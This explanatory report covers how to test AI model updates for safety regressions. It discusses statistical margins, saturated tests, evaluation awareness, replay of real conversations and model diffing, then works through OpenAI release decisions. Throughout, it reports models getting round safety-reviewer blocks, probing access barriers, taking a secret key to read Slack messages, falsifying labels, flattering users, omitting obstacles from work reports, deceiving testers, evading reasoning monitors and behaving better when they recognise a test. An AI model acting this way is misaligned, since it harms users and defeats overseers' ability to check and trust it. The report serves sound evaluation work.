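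Developers can solve part of this by writing the margins down before testing starts. The International Network describes such preregistration as best practice, with experiments and even draft reports approved before testers get access to the model. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.5 by saying beforehand which jump on a biochemistry test it would investigate. A group inside the company that isn't responsible for the release date could set the margins, with advice from experts on the harm in question, such as clinicians for self-harm.

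Regulators could set the margins instead, at least for the gravest risks, but so far they have mostly avoided numbers. The EU Code's exception for similarly safe models allows "negligible" differences on benchmarks without giving a figure. A single official number would suit some tests badly, because a one-point difference on a test of hard prompts doesn't mean the same thing as on a test of ordinary ones. Requiring developers to state and defend their own margins may be more realistic.

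Whoever decides, developers should publish the difference and its interval as well as the verdict. A reader who thinks one point is too generous can then apply a half-point margin to the same data.

### Losses that stay within the margin

A non-inferiority test allows small losses by design, and these can add up over several updates. Statisticians who study drug trials call this biocreep. Suppose the original version responds unsafely 5% of the time, each update raises that rate by 0.4 points, and the developer compares each version with the previous one, using a one-point margin and 16,600 prompts per version. Each update has about a 79% chance of passing because the 0.4-point increase is below the margin. After ten such updates, the failure rate has risen from 5% to 9%.

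Comparing each update with a fixed reference stops this quickly, as it does for small gains in capability. The third update is 1.2 points worse than the original, which exceeds the margin, and it has less than a 1% chance of passing. The developer can still accept the loss, but has to decide openly to give up more than a point, instead of letting the loss build up over several updates without anyone deciding to accept it. It could set one margin for the loss in a single update and another for the total.

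The reference for each measure should be the version that has been safest on it so far, which isn't always an old version. On prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 Instant's score rose from 0.913 to 0.967 over two updates. A later version that scored 0.92 would do slightly better than the original but fail more than twice as often as the best version. The highest of several scores tends to be partly luck, so the developer should retest that version alongside each update. Reusing its old score would let the same luck affect every later comparison.

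A developer that keeps results for every version can also look for a trend. Suppose it tests an original version and six updates, each on a separate set of 5,900 prompts, and the safety score falls by 0.2 points with every update. Any two consecutive versions differ by half a standard error, which is too small to detect. The first and last differ by 1.2 points, or three standard errors. A straight line fitted through all seven scores has a slope nearly four standard errors from zero, which is the clearest evidence of the decline, provided that the prompts and the grader have stayed comparable.

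## Keeping repeated tests valid and finding what they miss

A trend in scores across model versions is meaningful only if the test measures the same thing each time, and repeated tests often stop doing so. The prompts become too easy, the graders change, the training data starts to resemble the test, and models learn to recognise when they are being tested. These faults bias the score instead of adding noise, so asking more questions won't correct them. Even a sound test finds only the changes someone thought to look for, so developers also need ways to find changes nobody anticipated.

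### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can barely tell them apart. OpenAI's original refusal tests, the Standard evaluations, had become "relatively saturated", so the company introduced the harder Production Benchmarks.

Saturation hides declines as well as improvements. Suppose further training raises the odds of an unsafe answer by half on every prompt. The rate of safe answers would fall from 99.9% to 99.85% on easy prompts, and from 60% to 50% on hard ones. Reliably detecting the change takes about 79,000 prompts per version with the easy prompts and about 390 with the hard ones. A saturated test is still useful as a quick check, because a model that suddenly fails easy prompts has a serious fault.

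Harder replacements can saturate quickly too. OpenAI dropped its test of resistance to instructions planted in connected services as saturated four weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol scored perfectly on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI now relies on tests introduced with the July card, which use attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Astra resists 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 99.79% of those hidden in outside content, so these tests were nearly saturated eight weeks after their introduction.

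The models still had room to improve on a set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing several attempts and counting any success is a simple way to make a test harder for the model without writing new prompts.

Building a hard test from an old version's failures favours the new version. Suppose two versions are equally safe and each fails 500 of 10,000 prompts, but they share only 200 of these failures. On a test made of the old version's 500 failures, the old version fails 100% and the new one fails 40%.

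OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has this bias because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says it expected the older models to do badly. Much of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better against unfamiliar attackers that adapt during a conversation, but the 91.5-point gap exaggerates it. Testers could compare the versions more fairly by putting the same effort into finding new attacks on each.

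### Scores from different system cards

In its August card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable to these most recent results", because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It was still changing its jailbreak test, so it calls the August jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive".

The Astra card shows how much this can matter. One test begins just after an automated safety reviewer has blocked something the model tried to do. On 3 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs. On 22 September, after slightly updating its tests, it reported 7.3% for the same model. Some of the increase may be due to chance, but a later model that scored 6% would look worse than GPT-5.6 Sol by the first figure and better by the second.

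The difference between two published scores is the sum of two changes:

new score − old score = (new version − old version, both on the new test) + (new test − old test, both on the old version)

Only the first bracket describes the model, and to measure it the developer must run the reference version again on the new test. If the developer has kept the old version's answers, it can also regrade them with the new grader to see how much of the change comes from the grader alone. For example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's failure rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* because OpenAI's graders had changed since that model's card.

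### Training against the test

A test's questions or answers sometimes end up in the training data, often because they were public. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on it. On a version that OpenAI built from recently disclosed flaws, which the model was less likely to have seen in training, its best success rate was 5.5%. This gap probably overstates the effect of memory, because the original benchmark also measures progress short of a full attack and the newer flaws may be harder. But the gap is large enough to make the first score a poor guide to how well the model can exploit unfamiliar flaws.

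A developer can also overfit to a test without training on it. Suppose a team has 20 candidate snapshots that each answer safely 95% of the time, and it picks the one that scores best on 1,000 prompts. If chance moves each score independently by about 0.7 points, the winning score will average about 96.3%. On new prompts, the chosen snapshot will average 95%.

The usual protection is a held-out test, which the developer doesn't use to train the model or choose between snapshots. OpenAI generated half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test with an attacker that had produced none of the training data. Its later table gives only a combined score, *r*, but the score on the unfamiliar half must be at least 2*r* − 100%. On high-risk biology, Astra's combined score of 97.3% therefore means it scored at least 94.6% against the unfamiliar attacker. For GPT-6 Luna, which scored 73.8% overall, the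 minimum is only 47.6%, so readers can't tell how well its resistance carries over to new attacks.

Anthropic applies the same idea within individual coding tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.1's code through further tests hidden from the model, to check whether the model had written a real solution or merely satisfied the tests it was given.

A developer can be surer that it hasn't trained on a test if it writes the test after training ends. OpenAI did this for the test with the safety reviewer, in which Astra never tried to get round the block, and for a test in which models meet warnings or access errors during office work. In the office work test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round these barriers in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%.

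In another new test, models faced very hard hacking challenges with an easier, forbidden target planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not built training tasks to match this test, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra on hard hacking challenges, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software outside its task. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's result of zero was therefore valid for one kind of forbidden target, but not as a measure of whether Astra stays within bounds in general.

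A test is no longer held out once the developer uses its results to decide what to train next. If Astra's successor gets extra training on access errors because Astra failed 19% of the time, the developer needs a new test to find out whether the training worked more broadly.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is. It may also act carelessly if it mistakes a real system for a test.

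Testers usually measure this awareness by having another model look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. By this measure, awareness has mostly been rising. Anthropic saw an apparent slight increase from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, but only in scenarios with obvious clues. In September 2025, it reported such signs in about 13% of its audit conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion more often than Opus 4.7 overall, though results from one of Anthropic's auditing tools suggested the opposite.

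The September card for Astra includes three comparisons between OpenAI models. The coding tasks come from OpenAI employees' real work.

| Setting | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests, at the same reasoning effort | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Simulated coding work, first comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Simulated coding work, second comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.56% | GPT-6 Sol: 4.76% |

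These counts miss any awareness that a model doesn't write down, and newer models have more control over what they write. OpenAI told models how to word their reasoning, for example in alternating capitals. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A low count will become less reassuring as this control improves.

Experiments suggest that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model also mentioned tests more often. They found causal evidence that covert actions become rarer when the model is aware of a test and more common when it is unaware, so the true improvement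 may be smaller. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent suspicion of a test, the model behaved worse in some scenarios.

Some impressive improvements are hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo had only three days for testing and found a lot of evaluation awareness, so it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

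Conventional tests are easy for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned clues such as exam-style questions and requests to create a file called solution.py. Removing these clues would make tests more realistic, but the surest approach is to build tests from real use.

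### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one model probes another in long conversations that aren't fully scripted. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.1, an auditor model based on Opus 4 acted out scenarios, including one that gave the model being tested a chance to change its own safeguards. A scoring model rated every transcript from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, and people read a selection. Anthropic put Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 through the same scenarios so that differences in scenario difficulty wouldn't affect the comparison.

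One criterion was "concerning behaviour of any kind", so the audit could catch problems nobody had listed. The clearest change was the drop in cooperation with serious misuse, and Anthropic found no new kinds of behaviour in the transcripts that people read. But none of the eight criteria measured sycophancy, so Anthropic had only an impression that it was about the same in both versions. A regression like Grok 4.1's could have been harder to notice.

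Audits also miss problems. In July 2025, Anthropic tested its auditing agents on behaviours that researchers had planted in models, and one agent found 7 of 10. An auditor may share blind spots with the model it audits, particularly when both come from the same family, as they did in the audit of Opus 4.1.

Graders can also raise false alarms. When OpenAI retested Astra for "dots", its always-on agents, automated grading flagged one attempt to get round the safety reviewer and one attack on a forbidden target. People who checked the transcripts found both flags were wrong. Average scores depend heavily on the scenarios, so Anthropic advises readers to rely only on the differences between models.

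The Opus 4.1 audit needed roughly 28,000 to 74,000 conversation turns per version, plus the scoring. Repeating this for every update is practical. Reading enough transcripts to check whether the scores are right takes the most time.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. As Williams and colleagues describe it, there are five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old version, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
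2. Have the new version write the next reply.
3. Have another model search these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader for each known kind and count how often it occurs, which gives a forecast for the new version.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's tests with hard prompts did so in 7. The hard prompts also gave the wrong direction in the one case that replay missed. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, unsafe answers to hard prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real conversations rose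 from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

Replay was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Many rates had barely moved, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate in 8.

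The method's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked. Calculator hacking is also the method's best success at finding a new problem. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers established only afterwards that a replay would have revealed it before release.

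Replay regenerates only one reply, after a conversation with the old version. This could miss a fault that builds up slowly, such as going along with a distressed user a little more in each message. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that may not hold for every behaviour. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol's regression on self-harm appeared in long simulated conversations, where replaying single replies would be least likely to reveal it.

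Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and call outside services, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems would be reckless. For Astra, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses, using a reconstructed copy of the user's files. When a separate model compared simulated and original runs, it mistook the simulated run for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

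OpenAI's monitor classifies misbehaviour by kind and severity. On 54,218 tasks from employees, it flagged 34 of Astra's runs as serious and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the serious Astra runs, the model was asked to investigate duplicate notifications and took a secret key from a running service, which it used to read Slack messages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that serious flags fell by about half, but not that flags for searching for credentials became more common overall.

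Evaluation awareness was higher in the simulation than in the original runs, where it was 0.76%. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but awareness that the models didn't voice could still have affected the results.

The flags can be wrong too. OpenAI has a higher severity level for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, and only false alarms and artificial tests have ever triggered it. People can check Astra's 34 serious flags by hand, but not easily its roughly 7,400 minor ones. The comparison also took more than 108,000 simulated runs, each with its own tool responses and grading.

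Rare faults are harder to find. With about 700,000 real replies, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least three times in 100,000 replies, provided their audit recognised every kind that appeared ten or more times. A replay of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, which is accurate enough to serve as a warning but not to approve an update.

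### Comparing the models' internals

Model diffing compares the internal computations of two model versions rather than their outputs. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. An update often starts from the old version's weights, so the two versions' activations stay roughly comparable. The simplest method is to run the same texts through both versions, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences.

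In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found that this average can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when the texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into that data largely removed the trace. The method may therefore work less well on a commercial update, which usually combines many kinds of training.

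A more detailed method breaks the activations into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Anthropic researchers introduced a tool for this in 2024 called a crosscoder. It learns one list of features for both versions:

*h*_old(*x*) ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) · *a*ᵢ

*h*_new(*x*) ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) · *b*ᵢ

Here *h* stands for the activations on text *x*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of feature *i*, which is zero for most features on any one text. The lists *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are what the feature adds to the activations in the old and new versions. If *a*ᵢ is close to zero and *b*ᵢ isn't, the feature seems to exist only in the new version. Researchers then work out what it represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest. They can also strengthen or weaken it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

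OpenAI researchers used a related method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. One feature had grown stronger and responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better. Anthropic compared snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that features related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. These features became candidates for its experiment on evaluation awareness.

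*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the standard way of training crosscoders can label features as new when the old version already had them. A different training rule greatly reduced these false alarms. Even a feature that really is new may be harmless, so a developer should treat it as a reason to write a behaviour test, not as a finding of harm.

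Model diffing also needs both sets of weights, a lot of compute to learn the features, and skilled people to interpret them. Outsiders can't use it on closed models without the developer's help. Much of the work must be redone for each new model. For example, OpenAI trains the classifiers that monitor activations in its products separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. For now, model diffing makes most sense for updates whose training gives particular cause for suspicion.

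### When to repeat a test and when to replace it

Running the same test again can correct some of these faults, but it has no effect on others and can make a few worse.

| Fault | Effect of running the same test again | What helps more |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompts or grader | Corrects it, if the reference version runs too | Regrading saved answers to find the cause |
| Mistake in the settings | Corrects it only if someone finds the mistake first | A second team setting up the test independently |
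| Saturation | None | Harder prompts or more attempts |
| Prompts taken from the old version's failures | None | An equal search for failures in both versions |
| Training or selection against the test | Makes it worse if the results guide further training | New prompts that the training team hasn't seen |
| Evaluation awareness | Makes it worse if the transcripts enter the training data | Replay and more realistic scenarios |
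| No test for the behaviour | None | Audits, replay and model diffing |

The second row describes a real risk. OpenAI had to revise Astra's scores on medical questions 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. Rerunning the test with the same settings would have repeated the error.

Replacing a test interrupts the record of how the model has changed. To connect the old and new records, the developer should run both tests on the same version of the model at least once before dropping the old test. If the old test is merely saturated, the developer can keep using it as an alarm.

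Continuing to supply new prompts is the hardest part. A developer that has 5,000 unused prompts and uses 1,000 for each release would run out after five releases. At OpenAI's recent pace of one release every 17 days, that is less than three months.

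## Deciding whether to release, hold or withdraw an update

Even good tests seldom settle whether to release an update, because most updates do better than the previous version on some measures and worse on others, and two kinds of evidence about the same behaviour can conflict. Someone then has to decide whether to release the update, limit it to some users, hold it back for more training or, if it is already in use, withdraw it. OpenAI made four such decisions between April 2025 and October 2026, with very different outcomes.

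### GPT-4o: good scores and an uneasy feeling

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to praise almost anything users wrote. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit user who reported that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

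OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The update combined several training changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

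In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score makes up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs without real users, generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in a live trial and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch thought that it "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update based on the test scores and the users' response, and later described this decision as "the wrong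 call".

The live trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If a company trains a model to win users' approval and then asks whether users approve, a flattering model will pass. The testers' vague impression was therefore the only evidence that could have revealed the fault, and such impressions are easy to overrule when the measured results look good.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement and the live trial looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early,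 and announce even subtle updates.

### GPT-5.6: worse in simulation, unchanged in live use

In August 2026, by contrast, an offline test showed a regression in GPT-5.6 Sol's handling of self-harm, but a live trial did not. OpenAI had several other self-harm tests, all of which measured the share of replies that complied with its policies.

| Test on self-harm | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
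|---|---|---|
| Last reply in a fixed conversation | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| The same for users under 18 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Prompts with images | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| All replies in long simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 |

Only the long simulations showed a large change. In these, another model plays a distressed and difficult user and adapts to the tested model's replies. In simulations about self-harm, the share of Sol's replies that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Sol also did worse on emotional reliance (1.1% to 3.9%) and general mental health (0.9% to 1.9%). The smaller model, Luna, did worse on all three subjects. OpenAI singles out Sol's self-harm result as statistically significant. The decline in all six results is some further evidence against chance, although the tests overlap too much to count as six separate findings.

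Sol's score of 0.901 on the self-harm simulations was better than that of any model in everyday ChatGPT before the June update. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.839, and its May update scored 0.852. Sol still lost a little over half of the June update's gain.

Holding Sol back would also have kept its improvements from users. It made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen because models often get their facts wrong when answering them. Its score on a test of questions from clinicians rose from 38.4 to 54.0.

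OpenAI released the update, promising to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the simulations and the live trial disagreed. The disagreement has at least four possible explanations. Real users may rarely push the model as hard as the simulated ones do, in which case the regression is real but seldom matters. The safeguards outside the model may have stopped the bad replies, which would mean users depended on those safeguards more than before. The trial may have been too small or too short to detect the increase. Or the grader that searched the live conversations may have missed failures that build up slowly.

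Only the first explanation is fairly comforting. OpenAI didn't publish how many people took part in the trial or how long it lasted, so outsiders can't rule out the third.

### How much a live trial can detect

In a live trial, the developer randomly gives some users the new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares the two groups. This tests the whole product, including its safeguards and system prompt, and measures how often problems occur in real use. However, the groups have to be very large to measure rare problems.

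OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the old version gives an invented 2% of those users a bad reply in a week. The table gives the expected number of users in each group who receive a bad reply if the new version triples that rate or raises it by half. Each *z* value is the difference between the old and new numbers divided by its approximate standard error, √(old + new).

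| Users in each group | Old version | New version, rate tripled | New version, rate up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 9 (*z* = 1.7) | 4.5 (*z* = 0.5) |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 90 (*z* = 5.5) | 45 (*z* = 1.7) |
| 5,000,000 | 150 | 450 (*z* = 12) | 225 (*z* = 3.9) |

A trial with 100,000 people in each group would probably miss even a tripling in the rate of a problem this rare. With 5 million, the developer would notice a 50% increase within a week if its grader is accurate. Five million was 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025, so a company of OpenAI's size can get good evidence from a small share of its users, but a company with only a million users can't.

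What a trial measures matters as much as its size. In August, OpenAI checked for undesirable responses about self-harm, which is a much better test than the approval ratings that misled it over GPT-4o. The table shows what different kinds of evidence can and can't detect.

| Evidence | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with fixed prompts | Known faults, compared precisely between versions | Faults that nobody wrote a test for, or that build up over a conversation |
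| Simulated conversations | Faults that appear under long pressure | How often real users meet the fault |
| Expert testers | Unfamiliar changes in the model's manner | Rare faults, and the size of a change |
| Live trial that measures approval | Faults that annoy people | Faults that people enjoy, such as flattery |
| Live trial that measures bad replies | Changes in the product as a whole | Rare or slow harm, if the trial is small or short |

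Simulations and live trials measure different things, so a good result from one doesn't cancel a bad result from the other. In August, OpenAI had reason to think that the average user faced little extra danger, but it had less reason to think so about the few who talk to ChatGPT for hours in a crisis, the people the simulation imitates.

As a compromise, OpenAI could have released Sol but sent conversations about self-harm to the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant until it understood the discrepancy. OpenAI would have had to run an old model for longer and rely on a router to recognise those conversations. But it had itself suggested routing sensitive conversations to safer models, and the June version was the best it had on this measure.

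### GPT-6 Luna: less flattery, more errors

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna the ChatGPT model for the free plan and the cheap Go plan. It replaced that version 22 days later with one that writes shorter and less flattering replies. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges in its addendum for the update that the new version makes more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures it tested, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

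Its health scores fell too. The table compares them with the August model's scores, which OpenAI published in a different card, so changes in the grader may explain some of the difference between the August and October columns.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
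| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | No score | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error of the last score is about 0.97 points. If the earlier version's score has the same standard error and the two scores are independent, the drop of 3.05 points has a *z* of about 2.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard fell at both steps, so the losses added up.

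The shorter replies make the loss look smaller than it is. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length because long answers have more chances to earn points. In August, it deducted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The average reply went from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, so if OpenAI still used that formula, the unadjusted score fell from about 58.5 to 54.0, a loss of 4.5 points compared with 2.2 after the adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable, since a shorter answer is often more useful, but someone with a health question got less of what is on the doctors' checklist.

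Shorter replies don't explain the factual errors either. In August, OpenAI measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of replies with at least one error, each on three sets of prompts. The six measures in October are probably the same. Shorter replies normally make fewer claims and should be less likely to contain an error, but the share with errors went up, so the individual claims must have become less reliable.

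OpenAI may still have been right to release this version. Flattery can do serious harm, as the GPT-4o episode showed, and some people may prefer a blunter model that is wrong slightly more often. But OpenAI's release note gave no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery, as the specialist site Mixed, cited by Infobae, pointed out. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much users gained, although they can see much of what users lost. OpenAI had committed to measuring sycophancy before releases after the GPT-4o episode, so it presumably had a score it could have published.

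The people affected had little choice. Users on the free and Go plans, and anyone using ChatGPT without an account, got the new version. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only after using up their GPT-6 allowance.

Some of those free users are teenagers, so the tests for users under 18 also matter. OpenAI included such tests in its 7 October card. Infobae's report on the later update gives no scores for these tests, so it doesn't show whether the newer version treats teenagers better or worse.

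The August figures suggest that these tests may be too small to decide much. OpenAI reported "no statistically significant differences" from earlier models, although Sol's score on eating disorders had risen from 0.635 to 0.808. With separate samples, a rise that large would be significant unless the test had fewer than about 50 independent prompts. OpenAI may also have worded the sentence loosely. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 on sexual content for under-18s. On a test with 50 prompts, a drop from that score would be significant only if a later version scored about 0.89 or lower.

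### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects. It didn't reliably stay within what the user had authorised or reliably report the work it had done.

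GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model deceived testers more than its predecessors had.

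GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "laziness", OpenAI's term for an agent giving up before finishing a task, and this improvement may have been connected. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. An agent that lacks a password it needs, for example, can stop and ask or look for another way in. Training that rewards finished tasks favours looking for another way in, unless the reward also penalises the agent for going where it shouldn't.

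According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to look for the cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. It would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it evidently thought further training could correct the fault.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the version already in use, and the passages that thezvi quotes from the card give no scores for GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that simulate work as an agent. This suggests OpenAI had largely removed the problem with scope, or at least brought it back to GPT-6 Astra's level.

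The problem with honest reporting seems to have persisted in some form. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. If an agent reports that a program is finished without mentioning that one test kept failing, it misleads the user about the work. Similar misreporting helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to accept this, since leaving out an obstacle is less serious than inventing a result, and the rate may have been far below GPT-6.1's. But without GPT-6.1's scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new model met the standard that the old one failed, or whether the standard had changed. thezvi objects that even unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The objection has some merit, because GPT-6.2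 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to hold back than some other updates would have been. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so a delay took nothing away from them. An agent that exceeds its permissions can also do damage that withdrawing the model won't undo, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only two months earlier.

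### Pass marks and the power to block

OpenAI resolved the August conflict after seeing the results, and it has published no rule that would have settled the decision in advance. The decision may have been right, but it's safer to agree on the response to each kind of result before testing starts and record it in the same document as the margins for acceptable losses.

The table gives one set of suggested rules, based on these four cases. No developer is known to use exactly these rules.

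| Result | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|
| The model reaches a danger level that its safeguards don't cover | Hold |
| A loss exceeds the margin on a measure that the update must pass | Hold, or release without the affected use |
| A less important measure gets significantly worse | Retest with new prompts before a full release |
| Scores are fine but expert testers are uneasy | Write a test for what worries them, and wait for the result |
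| Offline tests and a live trial disagree | Limit the release to a small group until someone finds the cause |
| An improvement in one behaviour costs another | Release only if both have scores and someone accepts the loss in writing |

GPT-4o would have stopped at the fourth row, and a competent test for flattery would probably have caught the problem within days. GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped at the fifth row and been released to perhaps 1% of users. GPT-6 Luna would have reached the sixth row, and OpenAI might well have satisfied that row's requirement internally.

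No set of rules can cover every case, so someone needs the authority to make exceptions. Whoever approves an exception should record their name, the reason, and the result that would reverse it. That result should be specific enough for the people who watch the data to act on, as in "We will withdraw the update if bad replies on self-harm rise by half in a group of 5 million users", rather than "We will monitor this".

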